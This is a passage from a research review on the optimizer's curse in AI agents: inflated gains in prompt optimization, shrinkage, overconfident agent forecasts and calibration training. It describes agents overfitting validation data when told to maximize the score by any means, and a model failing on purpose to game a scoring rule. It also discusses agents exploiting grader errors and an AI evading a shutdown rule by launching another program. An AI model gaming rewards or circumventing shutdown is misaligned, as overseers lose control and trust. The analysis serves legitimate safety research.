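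The Bayesian rule did work for single decisions on fresh questions. When Hu and Tang replayed rounds this way with 16 questions, it gained 0.77 points per decision over greedy acceptance, mainly because it accepted a rewrite in 8 percent of decisions instead of 44 percent. More than half of the rewrites it accepted were still harmful. With 128 questions, its advantage almost disappeared.

### Lock-in

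Hu and Tang suggest that lock-in may explain the difference. Suppose the current instruction is truly right half the time but got 10 of the 16 selection questions right by luck. A rewrite that is truly right 56 percent of the time will lose to it if it gets 9 right. When the agent reuses the same questions, the luck in the current instruction's score acts as a hidden threshold for every later rewrite. Greedy acceptance may then already be about as cautious as the Bayesian rule is meant to be, in which case adding another threshold would mostly reject good rewrites.

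Several results fit this account. With 16 questions, the current instruction's score was too high by 7.6 points in the first three rounds and by 13.6 in the last ten. Rewrites that the agent accepted after an earlier acceptance were overrated by 5.2 points on average, whereas the model for fresh questions gives 9.7. In a test on TREC, agents that drew 64 new questions every round accepted twice as many rewrites as agents that reused theirs, but their true gain was 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 for the agents that reused questions. That test had only three runs of each kind, and the agents with new questions also produced fewer valid rewrites.

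The more luck a rewrite inherits, the weaker the threshold. If it keeps most of the current wording, it may give the same lucky answers, and the threshold largely disappears. Hu and Tang did not isolate lock-in as the cause, and it is unclear whether lock-in makes agents miss real improvements. In runs where they scored every rewrite on the held-out questions, the share that seemed to improve fell from 61 percent in the first round to 1.7 percent in the last ten rounds. But the share that truly gained more than 1.8 points fell almost as fast, from 32 to 2.3 percent, so the agents may mostly have run out of good ideas. The Bayesian rule also had a weak prior on GSM8K, where it did worst, because the prior came from a single pilot run.

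### Checking the report with an audit set

Shrinkage based on the log misses the luck that builds up in the current instruction's score, because that luck shifts the measured gains of all rewrites together. An audit set can measure it. Near the end of a run, Hu and Tang scored the original and the current instruction on 64 questions that the agent had never used for choosing. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what the agent had spent on testing rewrites. The table gives the typical size of the error in the reported gain (the root-mean-square error, in points):

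| Source of the reported gain | 16 selection questions | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection scores | 15.5 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| Shrunken selection scores | 10.7 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Audit of 64 questions | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |

The audit removed the average error, but 5.7 points is nearly as large as the average true gain in those runs. Confirming a gain of a few points would take several hundred audit questions. An agent with 256 selection questions gets a closer estimate from its own scores than from the audit, although that estimate is still 1.8 points too high on average. The audit also works only if the agent doesn't use the audit scores to decide which version to keep, because they would then become selection scores too.

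### Two widely used optimizers

Developers already use programs that improve instructions in this way. GEPA has a language model study failures and propose revisions, then returns the version with the best score on a validation set, which serves as its selection set. MIPROv2 writes a batch of instructions at the start and searches among them. Hu and Tang compared the gains implied by the validation scores with the true gains on held-out questions, using Qwen3.5-4B to perform the tasks:

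| Optimizer and task | Reported and true gain, 16 questions | Reported and true gain, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 45.0 and 18.5 | 17.0 and 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 22.5 and 3.7 | 4.5 and 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 and 5.8 | 12.1 and 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 and −1.6 | 2.5 and 0.1 |

Using 256 questions instead of 16 made GEPA's scores far more accurate but didn't improve its choices. Both versions had the same budget of 2,250 evaluations, so GEPA could collect 91 candidate programs with 16 questions but only 9 with 256. The extra search with 16 questions made up for the noisier scores. MIPROv2 searched nearly the same instructions in both cases, and the larger set doubled its true gain on TREC. These results don't cast doubt on GEPA's published results, which come from separate test sets.

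An agent can also skip the selection step, so that picking the best-scoring change can't inflate the result. Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers*, gave a coding agent a fixed set of recorded attempts at a task and asked it to write one improved instruction without scoring alternatives. Across four benchmarks, this raised accuracy by an average of 16.6 points, compared with 10.9 for GEPA working from the same tasks, though GEPA did better on spreadsheets.

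### Shrinking the gains of a live chatbot

A company that tests new instructions on its users gets fresh data from each test. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes eight cycles of such testing on Ash, a mental-health chatbot. In each cycle, a team of language-model agents analysed recent conversations and proposed new instructions. Clinicians reviewed the proposals, and the company then tested up to three of them against the current version for about two days. It adopted the candidate that most increased the share of users who returned the next day, unless that candidate did worse on safety or flattered users more.

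Multiplying the measured gains of the promoted candidates gives a total improvement of 29.4 percent. To correct this overestimate, Zhu and colleagues estimated a prior from all 19 candidates, including those that lost. In that prior, the true effects averaged 1.02 percent with a standard deviation of 1.88, while the typical measurement error was 3.05. The first promoted candidate had a measured gain of 5.91 percent, but its shrinkage factor was only 0.12, so its estimate fell to 1.63 percent. After shrinkage, the total was 13.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 4.4 to 22.7. A simulation of the selection process gave a similar total, 11.1 percent.

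Lock-in from reused questions is less of a concern here because each cycle measured the current version again on newly assigned users. But the company kept no users on the original instructions, so nobody can check the corrected total against a direct measurement. Retention across the whole product rose 13.7 percent over the same period, but this is weak support because the app was also changing in other ways.

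The company promoted candidates based on their raw results and shrank the gains only for its report. With this prior, a Bayesian rule would be more lenient than the company's. The average candidate was slightly helpful, so with typical noise the threshold formula gives −2.7 percent, which means the company should adopt even a candidate that measures slightly worse than the current version. Hu and Tang's rule became stricter because their average rewrite was harmful. But the case for leniency depends on an average from 19 candidates, and the true average could be close to zero.

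### Predicting each edit before testing it

An agent can also try to learn from the errors in its forecasts. In *Belief-Calibrated Optimization*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent improve the program that supplies a language model with tools and memory. Before testing an edit, the agent wrote down which tasks the edit should help and why. It then compared this prediction with the results and revised a persistent record of its beliefs, each with a confidence level and supporting evidence.

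In one run on GAIA, a set of questions that require research with tools, the agent predicted that answering from a short summary of the evidence would help with long tasks. This change fixed five tasks but broke four, because the summary step replaced answers that were already right. The agent then limited the step to cases without a usable answer. Five more tasks succeeded, no previously successful task failed, and the score on the selection tasks rose from 45.0 to 57.5 percent.

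Chen and colleagues compared the method with an otherwise identical agent that had no belief document. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on the selection set, followed by the held-out score:

| Benchmark | Without the document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval-s (memory) | 59.0 → 53.3 | 71.0 → 60.8 |
| LoCoMo (memory) | 41.2 → 37.5 | 47.5 → 45.3 |
| GAIA (research with tools) | 42.5 → 34.3 | 57.5 → 49.5 |
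| AppWorld (everyday apps) | 80.0 → 76.6 | 93.3 → 79.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 52.5 → 47.0 | 55.0 → 49.2 |

The document improved the held-out score on every benchmark, by 2.2 to 15.2 points, but it didn't make the selection scores more accurate. They exceeded the held-out scores by 8.0 points on average with the document and 5.3 without it. Each comparison used only one run per method. When the researchers ran shorter searches three times each on LongMemEval-s, agents with the document averaged a selection score of 46.7 percent, compared with 43.0 for agents without it and 42.7 for agents that kept free-form notes. Results for the same method differed by 7 to 13 points between runs, so these differences could be due to chance.

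The agent's forecasts also remained optimistic. In two runs that recorded them in detail, it predicted an overall improvement in all 60 rounds. Its instructions required it to propose an improvement every time, so it could not forecast that an edit would fail. The document still contained useful information. When Chen and colleagues gave the document to a model that had not designed the edits, 54 percent of the question types it expected to improve did, compared with 44 percent with no document and 46 percent with a falsified one.

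### Cleaner scores for research agents

AI research agents write and train machine-learning models, and choose among many attempts by validation score. In earlier work on Kaggle competitions, choosing the final entry by test score instead would have raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Agents can't see the test scores, so this figure measures what they lose by relying on validation scores. Researchers had also found that agents did worse if they searched too long, and attributed this to overfitting to the validation data.

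In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) traced most of the decline to inconsistent scoring. The agents normally evaluated their own work on data splits that changed between attempts, so a lucky split could make a poor model look best. In one case a bug produced a perfect validation score, which no later attempt could beat. The researchers therefore fixed the splits at the start, hid the labels and scored the work outside the agent. They used a tenth of the data to guide the search and another tenth only to choose the final entry.

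They measured results on 30 competitions by percentile rank, where 100 means first place among the human entrants. With the new scoring, agents averaged 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72. Without it, they averaged 56.8 and 56.3. The differences are 15.0 and 19.7 points, though the paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4. Choosing the final entry with the search data worked almost as well as choosing with the untouched data, which suggests that the agents had not memorized the search data. This change gave the agents better scores to choose with, whereas Hu and Tang's acceptance rules reinterpreted the same noisy scores.

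Reusing a selection set does little harm when the set is large. Noise of 8.8 points on 16 questions would shrink to 0.5 points on 5,000. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), research agents based on Claude repeatedly tested models on the same 5,000 to 50,000 validation items. On five classification tasks, the models' final validation scores were within 1.9 points of held-out accuracy. Telling the agents only whether each model had beaten the previous best worked at least as well as giving them the full score.

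The same agents overfitted badly when the researchers gave them direct access to the validation data and told them to maximize the validation score by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the held-out one. Bertran and colleagues detected these false gains by giving a fresh agent the training data and a very short summary of the method, but not the validation data. The fresh agent failed to match the validation result in all 38 of these cases, but in only 6 of the other 64.

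## Training agents to forecast their own results

Language-model agents are usually too optimistic about their own work. In two closely recorded runs, for example, the coding agent that Chen and colleagues studied expected every edit it made to help. Researchers have begun training agents to forecast their results more accurately. This training can make an agent's forecasts right on average without helping it tell good options from bad ones. It may also fail to correct for the optimizer's curse when the agent has more options than it had in training.

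### How far off untrained forecasts are

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave 100 software problems to three coding agents, each built on a different model. A second agent built on the same model estimated the probability of success, either before the attempt or after reading the finished fix:

| Model | Problems solved | Average forecast before the attempt | Average forecast after reading the fix |
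|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% |

The researchers also asked Claude for forecasts during the work. Its average forecast fell from 58 percent at the one-quarter point to 17 percent at the three-quarter point, which was below its true success rate. But the fall was little help in predicting success, since it was slightly larger in attempts that succeeded.

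Agents also tend to underestimate the resources a task will take. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five models working on four kinds of task. They then replayed each recording to the same model and asked at every step how many more tokens (units of text) or other resources, such as money and time, it would need. In all twenty combinations of model and task, underestimates were more common than overestimates. In failed attempts, the models usually recognized the problem only in the last fifth.

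Tests of newer models give more mixed results. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to forecast their success on command-line tasks before they started. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), whose main tests used GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, found that agents mostly overestimate how long a task will take them, so their forecasts are not always too optimistic. People tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take.

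### Why overconfidence is not the optimizer's curse

Because Kaddour and colleagues picked their 100 problems at random and counted every forecast, unbiased forecasts for the GPT agent would have averaged about 35 percent. The actual average was 73 percent, so the estimates themselves were biased. This differs from the optimizer's curse, which arises from selecting options for their high estimates, even when every estimate is unbiased.

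To measure the curse in a biased agent, we would have to compare its errors on the actions it chose with its errors on all the actions it considered. If it overrates all its plans by 20 points on average and its chosen plans by 30, choosing accounts for the extra 10. Kaddour and colleagues' experiment can't separate an agent's general bias from the effect of choosing. If an agent weighed several fixes and submitted the one that looked best, a little of its overconfidence could come from choosing.

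Predictions that are well calibrated before an agent chooses can still overestimate the action it picks, as Bastani and colleagues point out. Seven of the papers they surveyed cited calibrated predictions to support their reported gains.

### Level and discrimination

Forecasts can be too high or too low on average, or they can fail to separate successes from failures. The ability to separate them is called discrimination. Researchers usually measure it as the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

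A model can be poorly calibrated and still discriminate reasonably well. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes a model that estimated its chance of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its forecasts averaged 62 percent, which implies about 54 solutions, but it found only 9. Its discrimination was still 0.71. It solved 3 of the 61 problems with forecasts below 70 percent, 3 of the 17 with forecasts in the seventies, and 3 of the 9 with forecasts of 80 percent or more. Someone with time for only nine problems would have got three solutions by choosing those with the highest forecasts, and about one by picking at random.

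The average squared error of these forecasts was 0.351. Always forecasting 50 percent would have given an error of 0.25, and always forecasting 10 percent would have given 0.093. Replacing each forecast with the actual success rate of similar forecasts lowers the error only slightly more, to 0.083. Almost all the improvement comes from correcting the overall level of the forecasts, which doesn't require knowing which problems are hard.

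Kaddour and colleagues separated the two kinds of improvement in their own experiment. They told the reviewing agent to look for bugs in the finished fix instead of simply judging whether it was correct. This lowered the forecasts of all three models, but in different ways:

| Model | Average fall when the fix was correct | Average fall when it was wrong | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 → 0.55 |
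| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 → 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 → 0.64 |

The new instruction lowered nearly all of GPT's forecasts by about the same amount. It lowered Gemini's and Claude's wrong forecasts more than their right ones, but with so few problems, these differences could be due to chance.

Rescaling corrected the overall level of GPT's forecasts better than the bug-hunting instruction did. The researchers used Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve from stated forecasts to observed success rates and replaces each forecast with the curve's value. They measured calibration error by grouping similar forecasts and averaging the gap between each group's mean forecast and its success rate. The instruction reduced this error from 0.42 to 0.30, and rescaling reduced it to 0.01. Rescaling with a rising curve keeps the forecasts in the same order,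 so it leaves discrimination unchanged. An agent that forecast 35 percent for every problem would also have almost no calibration error, but its forecasts would be useless for choosing between problems.

Correcting the overall level of an agent's forecasts can still improve its decisions about whether to act at all. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming contracts in a row. Each paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and the model could complete only half of them, so accepting everything earned nothing on average. GPT-4.1 stayed overconfident and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts somewhat after seeing its failures, and by the fifth contract it was accepting only about half. Its profits rose even though it got no better at telling which contracts it could complete. All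 the models made roughly sensible decisions given their forecasts, so the inflated forecasts cost them money.

But agents don't always act on their predictions. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026), models ran a simulated produce wholesaler for 90 days. In 107 of the 136 cases where a model wrote down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60 percent of that amount. When the researchers replayed some episodes with the restocking that the agent's own notes had called for, the business did better. Training such an agent to forecast demand more accurately would achieve little unless it also learned to order according to its forecasts.

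Better discrimination can help an agent act well. *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) found that one agent's stated confidence on hard coding tasks had a discrimination of 0.60, while a second model that scored the agent's actions reached 0.83. When the researchers showed agents this kind of score alongside the result of each action, task success rose by 12 and 14 percentage points on two benchmarks.

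### Rewarding truthful forecasts

Developers can train an agent to forecast by having it state a probability of success c, letting it act, and giving it the reward

1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true probability of success is p, the average reward is

1 − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)².

The agent's forecast affects only the last term, which is zero when c = p and lowers the reward otherwise. An agent that succeeds 35 percent of the time gets an average reward of 0.77 if it forecasts 35 percent, 0.65 if it forecasts 0 and 0.63 if it forecasts 73 percent. A reward that is highest on average when the forecast matches the true probability is called a proper scoring rule. If the reward were one minus the absolute difference between c and Y, the same agent would do best by always forecasting 0.

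An agent that can influence the outcome has another way to score well. It can fail on purpose, forecast 0 and collect the full reward of 1 every time. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid this by also rewarding success. In their method, known as RLCR, a model answers a question, states its confidence q, and receives

Y − (q − Y)².

With a truthful forecast, the average reward is p − p(1 − p), which equals p², so an answer that is more likely to be right earns more on average, and a deliberately wrong one earns nothing. Some proper scoring rules can't replace the squared error here. A common alternative scores the forecast by the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. Under that rule, an honest answer with a 60 percent chance of being right would earn about −0.07 on average, so the model would do better to answer wrongly on purpose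 and earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions:

| Training | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other questions: correct | Other questions: calibration error |
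|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.53 | 53% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63% | 0.37 | 54% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62% | 0.03 | 56% | 0.21 |

The model trained with RLCR was almost as accurate as the one trained the ordinary way, and its calibration error nearly disappeared on the kind of question it had trained on. Discrimination also improved, from 0.50 to 0.69. On other questions, the calibration error was still 0.21. This could be because the model had partly learned how often it succeeds on HotpotQA, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

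In theory, all proper scoring rules reward the same honest forecast, but models trained with different rules can perform differently in practice. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used five such rules to train models to predict real-world events. The model trained on squared error had the best discrimination, and the one trained on the logarithmic rule had the lowest calibration error.

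### What an agent learns from its own attempts

Damani and colleagues' model forecasts whether a single answer is right. An agent may need dozens of actions to finish a task, and an action that looks sensible can still fail to bring it closer to finishing. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) therefore trained an agent to forecast at every step whether the whole attempt would succeed. The agent was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model playing ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. In each round of training, it made six attempts at each of four tasks. Each step earned a reward for how well its forecast matched the attempt's outcome, in addition to the reward for success.

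Hathidara tried four versions of the reward. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent still solved about a fifth of its tasks. Much of the improvement in calibration came from learning the overall success rate. The average forecast fell from 48 percent to between 8 and 16 percent, while only 6 percent of steps belonged to successful attempts, which are shorter than failed ones. Over the first three steps of each attempt, the trained agent's average squared error was between 0.137 and 0.157, compared with 0.161 for an agent that always forecast 20 percent.

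Part of the remaining error may come from the reward itself. Hathidara added a small bonus to each version of the reward to stop forecasts from collapsing to 0 or 1. In one version, the bonus for a forecast c was 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), which is largest at 50 percent. With this bonus, the forecast that earns the highest expected reward is (p + 0.2)/1.4 rather than the true success rate p. For a success rate of 6 percent, that forecast is about 18 percent, which is too high by roughly 0.13. The measured calibration error for this version was 0.115.

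Training also improved discrimination in the first three steps of an attempt, from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. An agent rewarded only for stating its forecasts in the right format reached 0.71. An agent can score well on discrimination by knowing which tasks are hard, or by telling promising attempts from poor ones at the same task. Hathidara tested the second ability by comparing only attempts at the same task, and found no reliable improvement. The agent had mainly learned to recognize earlier which tasks it would fail. Before training, it usually forecast 50 percent at the first step, whatever the task.

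An agent that chooses between several plans for one task needs to discriminate between attempts at the same task, the ability that hardly changed. In TextWorld, another text game, this discrimination improved by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three, although the gain disappeared over whole episodes. The agent also succeeded in 26 percent of attempts instead of 15.

Lin and colleagues also found that some parts of forecasting are harder to learn than others. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on examples, and its accuracy in judging whether a task was still feasible rose from 26 to about 90 percent. Predicting a range for the remaining cost was much harder. Even after further training by reinforcement learning, the true cost fell inside the predicted range at most 47 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning without the examples failed completely.

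Imprecise forecasts can still be useful. Stopping whenever the agent declared a task impossible cut the tokens used on failed attempts by 28 to 64 percent and reduced the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

### Scoring only the chosen action

The same kind of reward could correct for the optimizer's curse, although none of this training was designed to do so. Suppose an agent estimates the value of several options, takes the one that looks best, and forecasts its outcome. The agent is then rewarded with minus the squared difference between forecast and outcome. The forecast with the highest expected reward is the average value of the options it chooses when it sees such estimates. If those options tend to turn out worse than estimated, the agent gets more reward by forecasting below its estimates.

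Take three options again, where the prior has mean 0 and variance 1 and the noise has variance 1. The raw estimates are right on average over all three options, so an agent that could only subtract a fixed amount would learn to subtract nothing if training scored all of them. If training scores only the chosen option, the agent will learn to subtract 0.60, the average disappointment.

Halving each estimate, as the shrinkage formula prescribes, is a better correction than subtracting a fixed amount, because higher estimates overshoot by more. The average squared error for the chosen option is 1.14 with raw estimates, 0.78 with the fixed discount and 0.50 with halving. The reward is therefore higher for halving, but an agent can get more than half of the improvement by learning the fixed discount.

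If the options are independent, an agent could also learn from randomly picked options that it should halve its estimates. Scoring the chosen option matters more when the options have something in common. With related drug compounds, for example, the fraction of the estimate that was right to keep for a randomly picked compound was too large for the compound with the highest estimate.

### From three options to thirty

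The fixed discount and halving both remove the average disappointment in training, but they behave very differently when the number of options changes. Hu and Tang give a formula for the average disappointment with raw estimates. It is

(1 − s) × (standard deviation of the estimates) × κ,

where s is the shrinkage factor and κ is the average highest value among that many draws from a standard bell curve. Here s is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.41. For three options κ is 0.85, which gives 0.60. For thirty options it is 2.04, which gives 1.44. An agent that subtracts 0.60 is therefore still disappointed by about 0.85 when it chooses from thirty options:

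| Number of options | No correction | Subtract 0.60 | Halve the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.60 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| 30 | 1.44 | 0.85 | 0.00 |

Halving each estimate is right only when the noise and the true values have the same variance. If the noise variance rises to 4, the agent should keep a fifth of each estimate. If it still keeps half, its average disappointment is 0.57 with three options and 1.37 with thirty. To correct its estimates in new situations, the agent has to learn how much true values vary and how noisy each estimate is, and shrink each estimate accordingly. Training in which the noise never changes gives the agent no reason to learn this, since halving already earns the highest possible reward.

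*StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests how overconfidence changes with the number of options. The experiment used a verifier, a model that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. Among individual answers that the verifier rated between 80 and 90 percent, 92 percent were correct. Among answers rated in the same range but chosen as the highest-rated of 32 answers to the same question, only 78 percent were correct. The researchers repeated the test with many pairs of verifiers and answering models, and overconfidence grew with the number of answers in all 126 runs.

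All the answers to a question share its difficulty. If the highest-rated of 32 answers is rated only 85 percent, the other 31 are rated even lower, which suggests that the question is hard. Consistent with this, answers rated between 80 and 90 percent were correct 76 percent of the time when the other answers to the same question had low ratings, and 98 percent of the time when the others had high ratings.

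Zhuang and colleagues corrected the forecasts with a formula fitted to chosen answers. The formula uses the chosen answer's rating, the average rating of all the answers, and the number of answers. They fitted it with 1, 4 and 16 answers and tested it with between 2 and 32. Uncorrected forecasts were 0.8 to 14.6 percentage points too high, while corrected forecasts ranged from 1.2 points too low to 0.3 points too high, so the correction also worked for different numbers of answers. It worked less well on new kinds of questions, where forecasts could still be 6.1 points too high.

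The same study supports scoring only what the system chooses. A developer might accept only answers rated above a threshold, set so that at most 5 percent of the accepted answers are wrong. When the researchers set this threshold using individual answers, the error rate among answers chosen as the best of 16 exceeded 5 percent in 44 of 67 cases, compared with none when they set it using chosen answers.

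However, Zhuang and colleagues fitted their formula from outside, and the verifier itself learned nothing from the choices. None of the experiments described here trained an agent on its own choices and then changed the number of options. Such an experiment could work as follows:

1. Give the agent sets of three options with noisy estimates, and let it choose one and forecast its value.
2. Train the choice on the value obtained, and the forecast on its squared error for the chosen option.
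3. Stop training, and test the agent with 1, 10 and 30 options.
4. Test it again with options whose estimates differ in noise.

The two rewards in the second step have to stay separate. If the squared error also influenced the choice, the agent would learn to prefer predictable options over good ones. Damani and colleagues' combined reward avoids this problem for answers that are either right or wrong, but not for outcomes that vary in size.

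The third step would test whether the agent had learned a fixed discount or shrinkage. An agent that had learned to subtract 0.60 would forecast 0.60 too low with a single option and 0.85 too high with thirty, while one that had learned to shrink would be right in both cases. The fourth step would test whether the training had improved the agent's choices. If one option had a reading of 3 with a noise variance of 4, and another had a reading of 2 with a noise variance of 1, an agent with a fixed discount would still choose the first, while one that had learned to allow for noise would choose the second.

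## Would an agent that understands the bias avoid it?

Developers may not need to train an agent to correct for the optimizer's curse if it can work out the correction itself. An agent that overestimates its plans gets less of whatever it wants, so it has a reason to fix the problem. People who study how advanced AI systems might go wrong disagree about how far this incentive would lead an agent to correct the bias. Their usual example is an agent that wants to make diamonds, because that goal sounds simple.

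### The case for self-correction

One argument is that statisticians solved the problem long ago, so a competent agent will find their solution and apply it. Besides adjusting its estimates, the agent could test its theories before acting on them. Suppose a familiar action is worth 1, while a new one is worth 12 if the agent's theory about it is right and −1,000 if the theory is wrong. If the agent is 99 percent sure of the theory, the new action averages 1.88 and looks better. At 98.9 percent it would average only 0.87, so a little overconfidence is enough to reverse the ranking. If a test that lowers the payoff by 1 can show whether the theory is right, the agent will average 10.89 by testing first and then choosing the better action, so it should look for such a test before it acts.

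Human experts have often failed to apply the known solutions. Gelman writes in *The optimizer's curse* that other researchers have cited his 2007 article, which offered two of these solutions, only three times in 20 years. An agent may know more statistics than most people, but to avoid the bias it also has to notice when the statistics apply to its own planning.

Another argument is that an agent can reduce the bias by thinking about how it plans. A participant in the online discussion *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* points out that people don't compare every conceivable plan. They build on ways of planning that have worked before, and they avoid methods that are likely to mislead them, such as paying someone to write the most convincing-looking plan. An agent that planned like this would compare fewer plans, so noise would inflate its forecasts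 less. An agent that compared a million equally good plans would overestimate the one that looked best by nearly 5 standard deviations of the noise, on average.

The agent can also evaluate its search methods. Before it compares a thousand plans, it can consider what usually happens when it picks the best-looking one. Suppose the values of ordinary plans follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the agent estimates them exactly. But one plan in 1,000 is misleading, meaning that it looks better than any ordinary plan but is worth −10.

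| Plans compared | Chance that at least one is misleading | Average value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.42 |
| 35 | 3% | 1.69 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −5.13 |

An agent that knew these figures would compare about 35 plans and then stop. It would avoid most of the harm without being able to tell which plans are misleading.

### Errors the agent doesn't know about

This calculation works only if the agent knows how common misleading plans are. If it believes that only one plan in 100,000 is misleading, it will compare about 2,000 plans and expect an average result of 3.2. If the real rate is one in 1,000, the average will be −8.2 instead. The agent has to estimate this rate with the same abilities that fail to recognize misleading plans, so it may well get the rate wrong too.

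Even an agent that corrects for noise will tend to choose plans whose noise it underestimates. Suppose it compares 100 plans whose true values have mean 0 and variance 1, and every estimate has a noise variance of 4. It should multiply each estimate by one fifth. For ten of the plans, however, it wrongly believes that the noise variance is 1, so it multiplies their estimates by one half. The agent will choose one of those ten plans about four times in five. On average, it will forecast a value of about 1.8 for its chosen plan and get about 0.8. An agent that judged the noise correctly would get about 1.1 on average, as it forecast.

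An agent's own search can lead it to misleading plans even when no one is trying to deceive it. Another participant in *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* describes a common design in which one network predicts the results of actions, another suggests promising actions, and a third estimates how good the results are. The agent searches for the action with the best estimated result. If the third network greatly overvalues a few unusual results, the search will tend to find them. It is therefore not enough for the agent to refuse to imagine a hostile superintelligence that might deceive it, as has been suggested.

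The same participant doubts that ordinary training would make the planner cautious. Suppose the planner finds an overvalued result every 100 training steps, and the trainers need 50 steps to correct its value. During those 50 steps, training reinforces the planner's habit of trying strange tricks. The correction then changes the value estimate but doesn't discourage the habit. In a new environment, the planner may find overvalued results that never came up in training. The defender of self-correction replies that ordinary diamond-making earns reward all the time, so the habit of trying tricks would gradually lose influence. Neither offers an experiment to settle this.

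### When a high score is the goal

Some agents would have no reason to correct the bias even if they understood it. Turner and Baker (2022), in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, imagine a mother who wants her child to work hard. She could make the child care about hard work or about plans that she would rate as hard work. If she is attracted to the gym teacher, she might overrate plans that involve spending time near the teacher. A child who cares about hard work would want to discount those ratings, but a child who cares about the ratings themselves would want to exploit the error. The second child would not be disappointed by a mistakenly high rating, and learning about the optimizer's curse would only make such mistakes easier for that child to find.

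Readers of *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* disagreed about how people choose plans. One thought that human brains optimize the output of an internal grader. Another thought that people combine a sense of which plans are plausible with a judgement of whether they would work. To illustrate the difference, a reader imagined asking for a 600-token essay in praise of a company. Sampling from a language model would usually produce a reasonable essay, but searching for the text with the highest score might produce the word "good" 600 times. Best-of-N lies between these two methods, since it samples plausible answers but selects more strongly as N grows. Considering only plausible plans therefore protects an agent less if it considers a great many of them.

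### Noisy forecasts and mistaken values

An agent that cares about more than ratings may still have learned to care about slightly the wrong thing. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Goodness estimate biaser*, groups this problem with the optimizer's curse. He uses the term for anything that would predictably make an AI's plans less good than the AI estimates. People's disappointment with a plan then has two parts:

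estimate − value to people = (estimate − value to the agent) + (value to the agent − value to people).

The first bracket is the error in the agent's forecast, and the second is the error in its values. If the agent's values are right, the second bracket is zero, and correcting the forecast helps both the agent and its owners. For example, if the agent expects to make 100 diamonds and makes 80, both get 20 fewer than the agent expected.

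*Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* discusses "Liemonds", imaginary fakes that the agent counts as diamonds. Suppose the agent can make either 100 diamonds or 1,000 Liemonds, which are easier to make. It forecasts 1,000 and makes 1,000, so its forecast is correct by its own standard, but the people who wanted diamonds get none. More accurate forecasting could even make things worse for them, because an agent that was unsure whether its method for making fakes would work might have made the diamonds instead.

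People can suffer from the optimizer's curse even if the agent perfectly forecasts how much it will value each plan. Suppose the value of a plan to people has variance 1, and the error in the agent's values is independent and also has variance 1. The agent's favorite of thirty plans is then worth 2.89 to the agent on average, but only 1.44 to people. People could halve the agent's forecasts to estimate the value to themselves, but the agent has nothing to correct, because its forecasts are accurate by its own values. If the errors in its values are heavy-tailed or systematic, as they can be in a flawed reward model, considering more plans may also lead to worse choices for people.

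Yudkowsky gives two reasons to expect the gap to grow as an AI searches more widely. An AI that has learned its values imperfectly may judge ordinary plans well, but the highest-scoring plan is likely to be an extreme one where its values are wrong, or one that sacrifices something it never learned to value. If a rule blocks one bad plan, the AI may also find a similar one that the rule doesn't cover. For example, an AI forbidden to resist being shut down might start another program to pursue its goals, and then let people switch off its own hardware. It could do this without wanting to defeat its designers.

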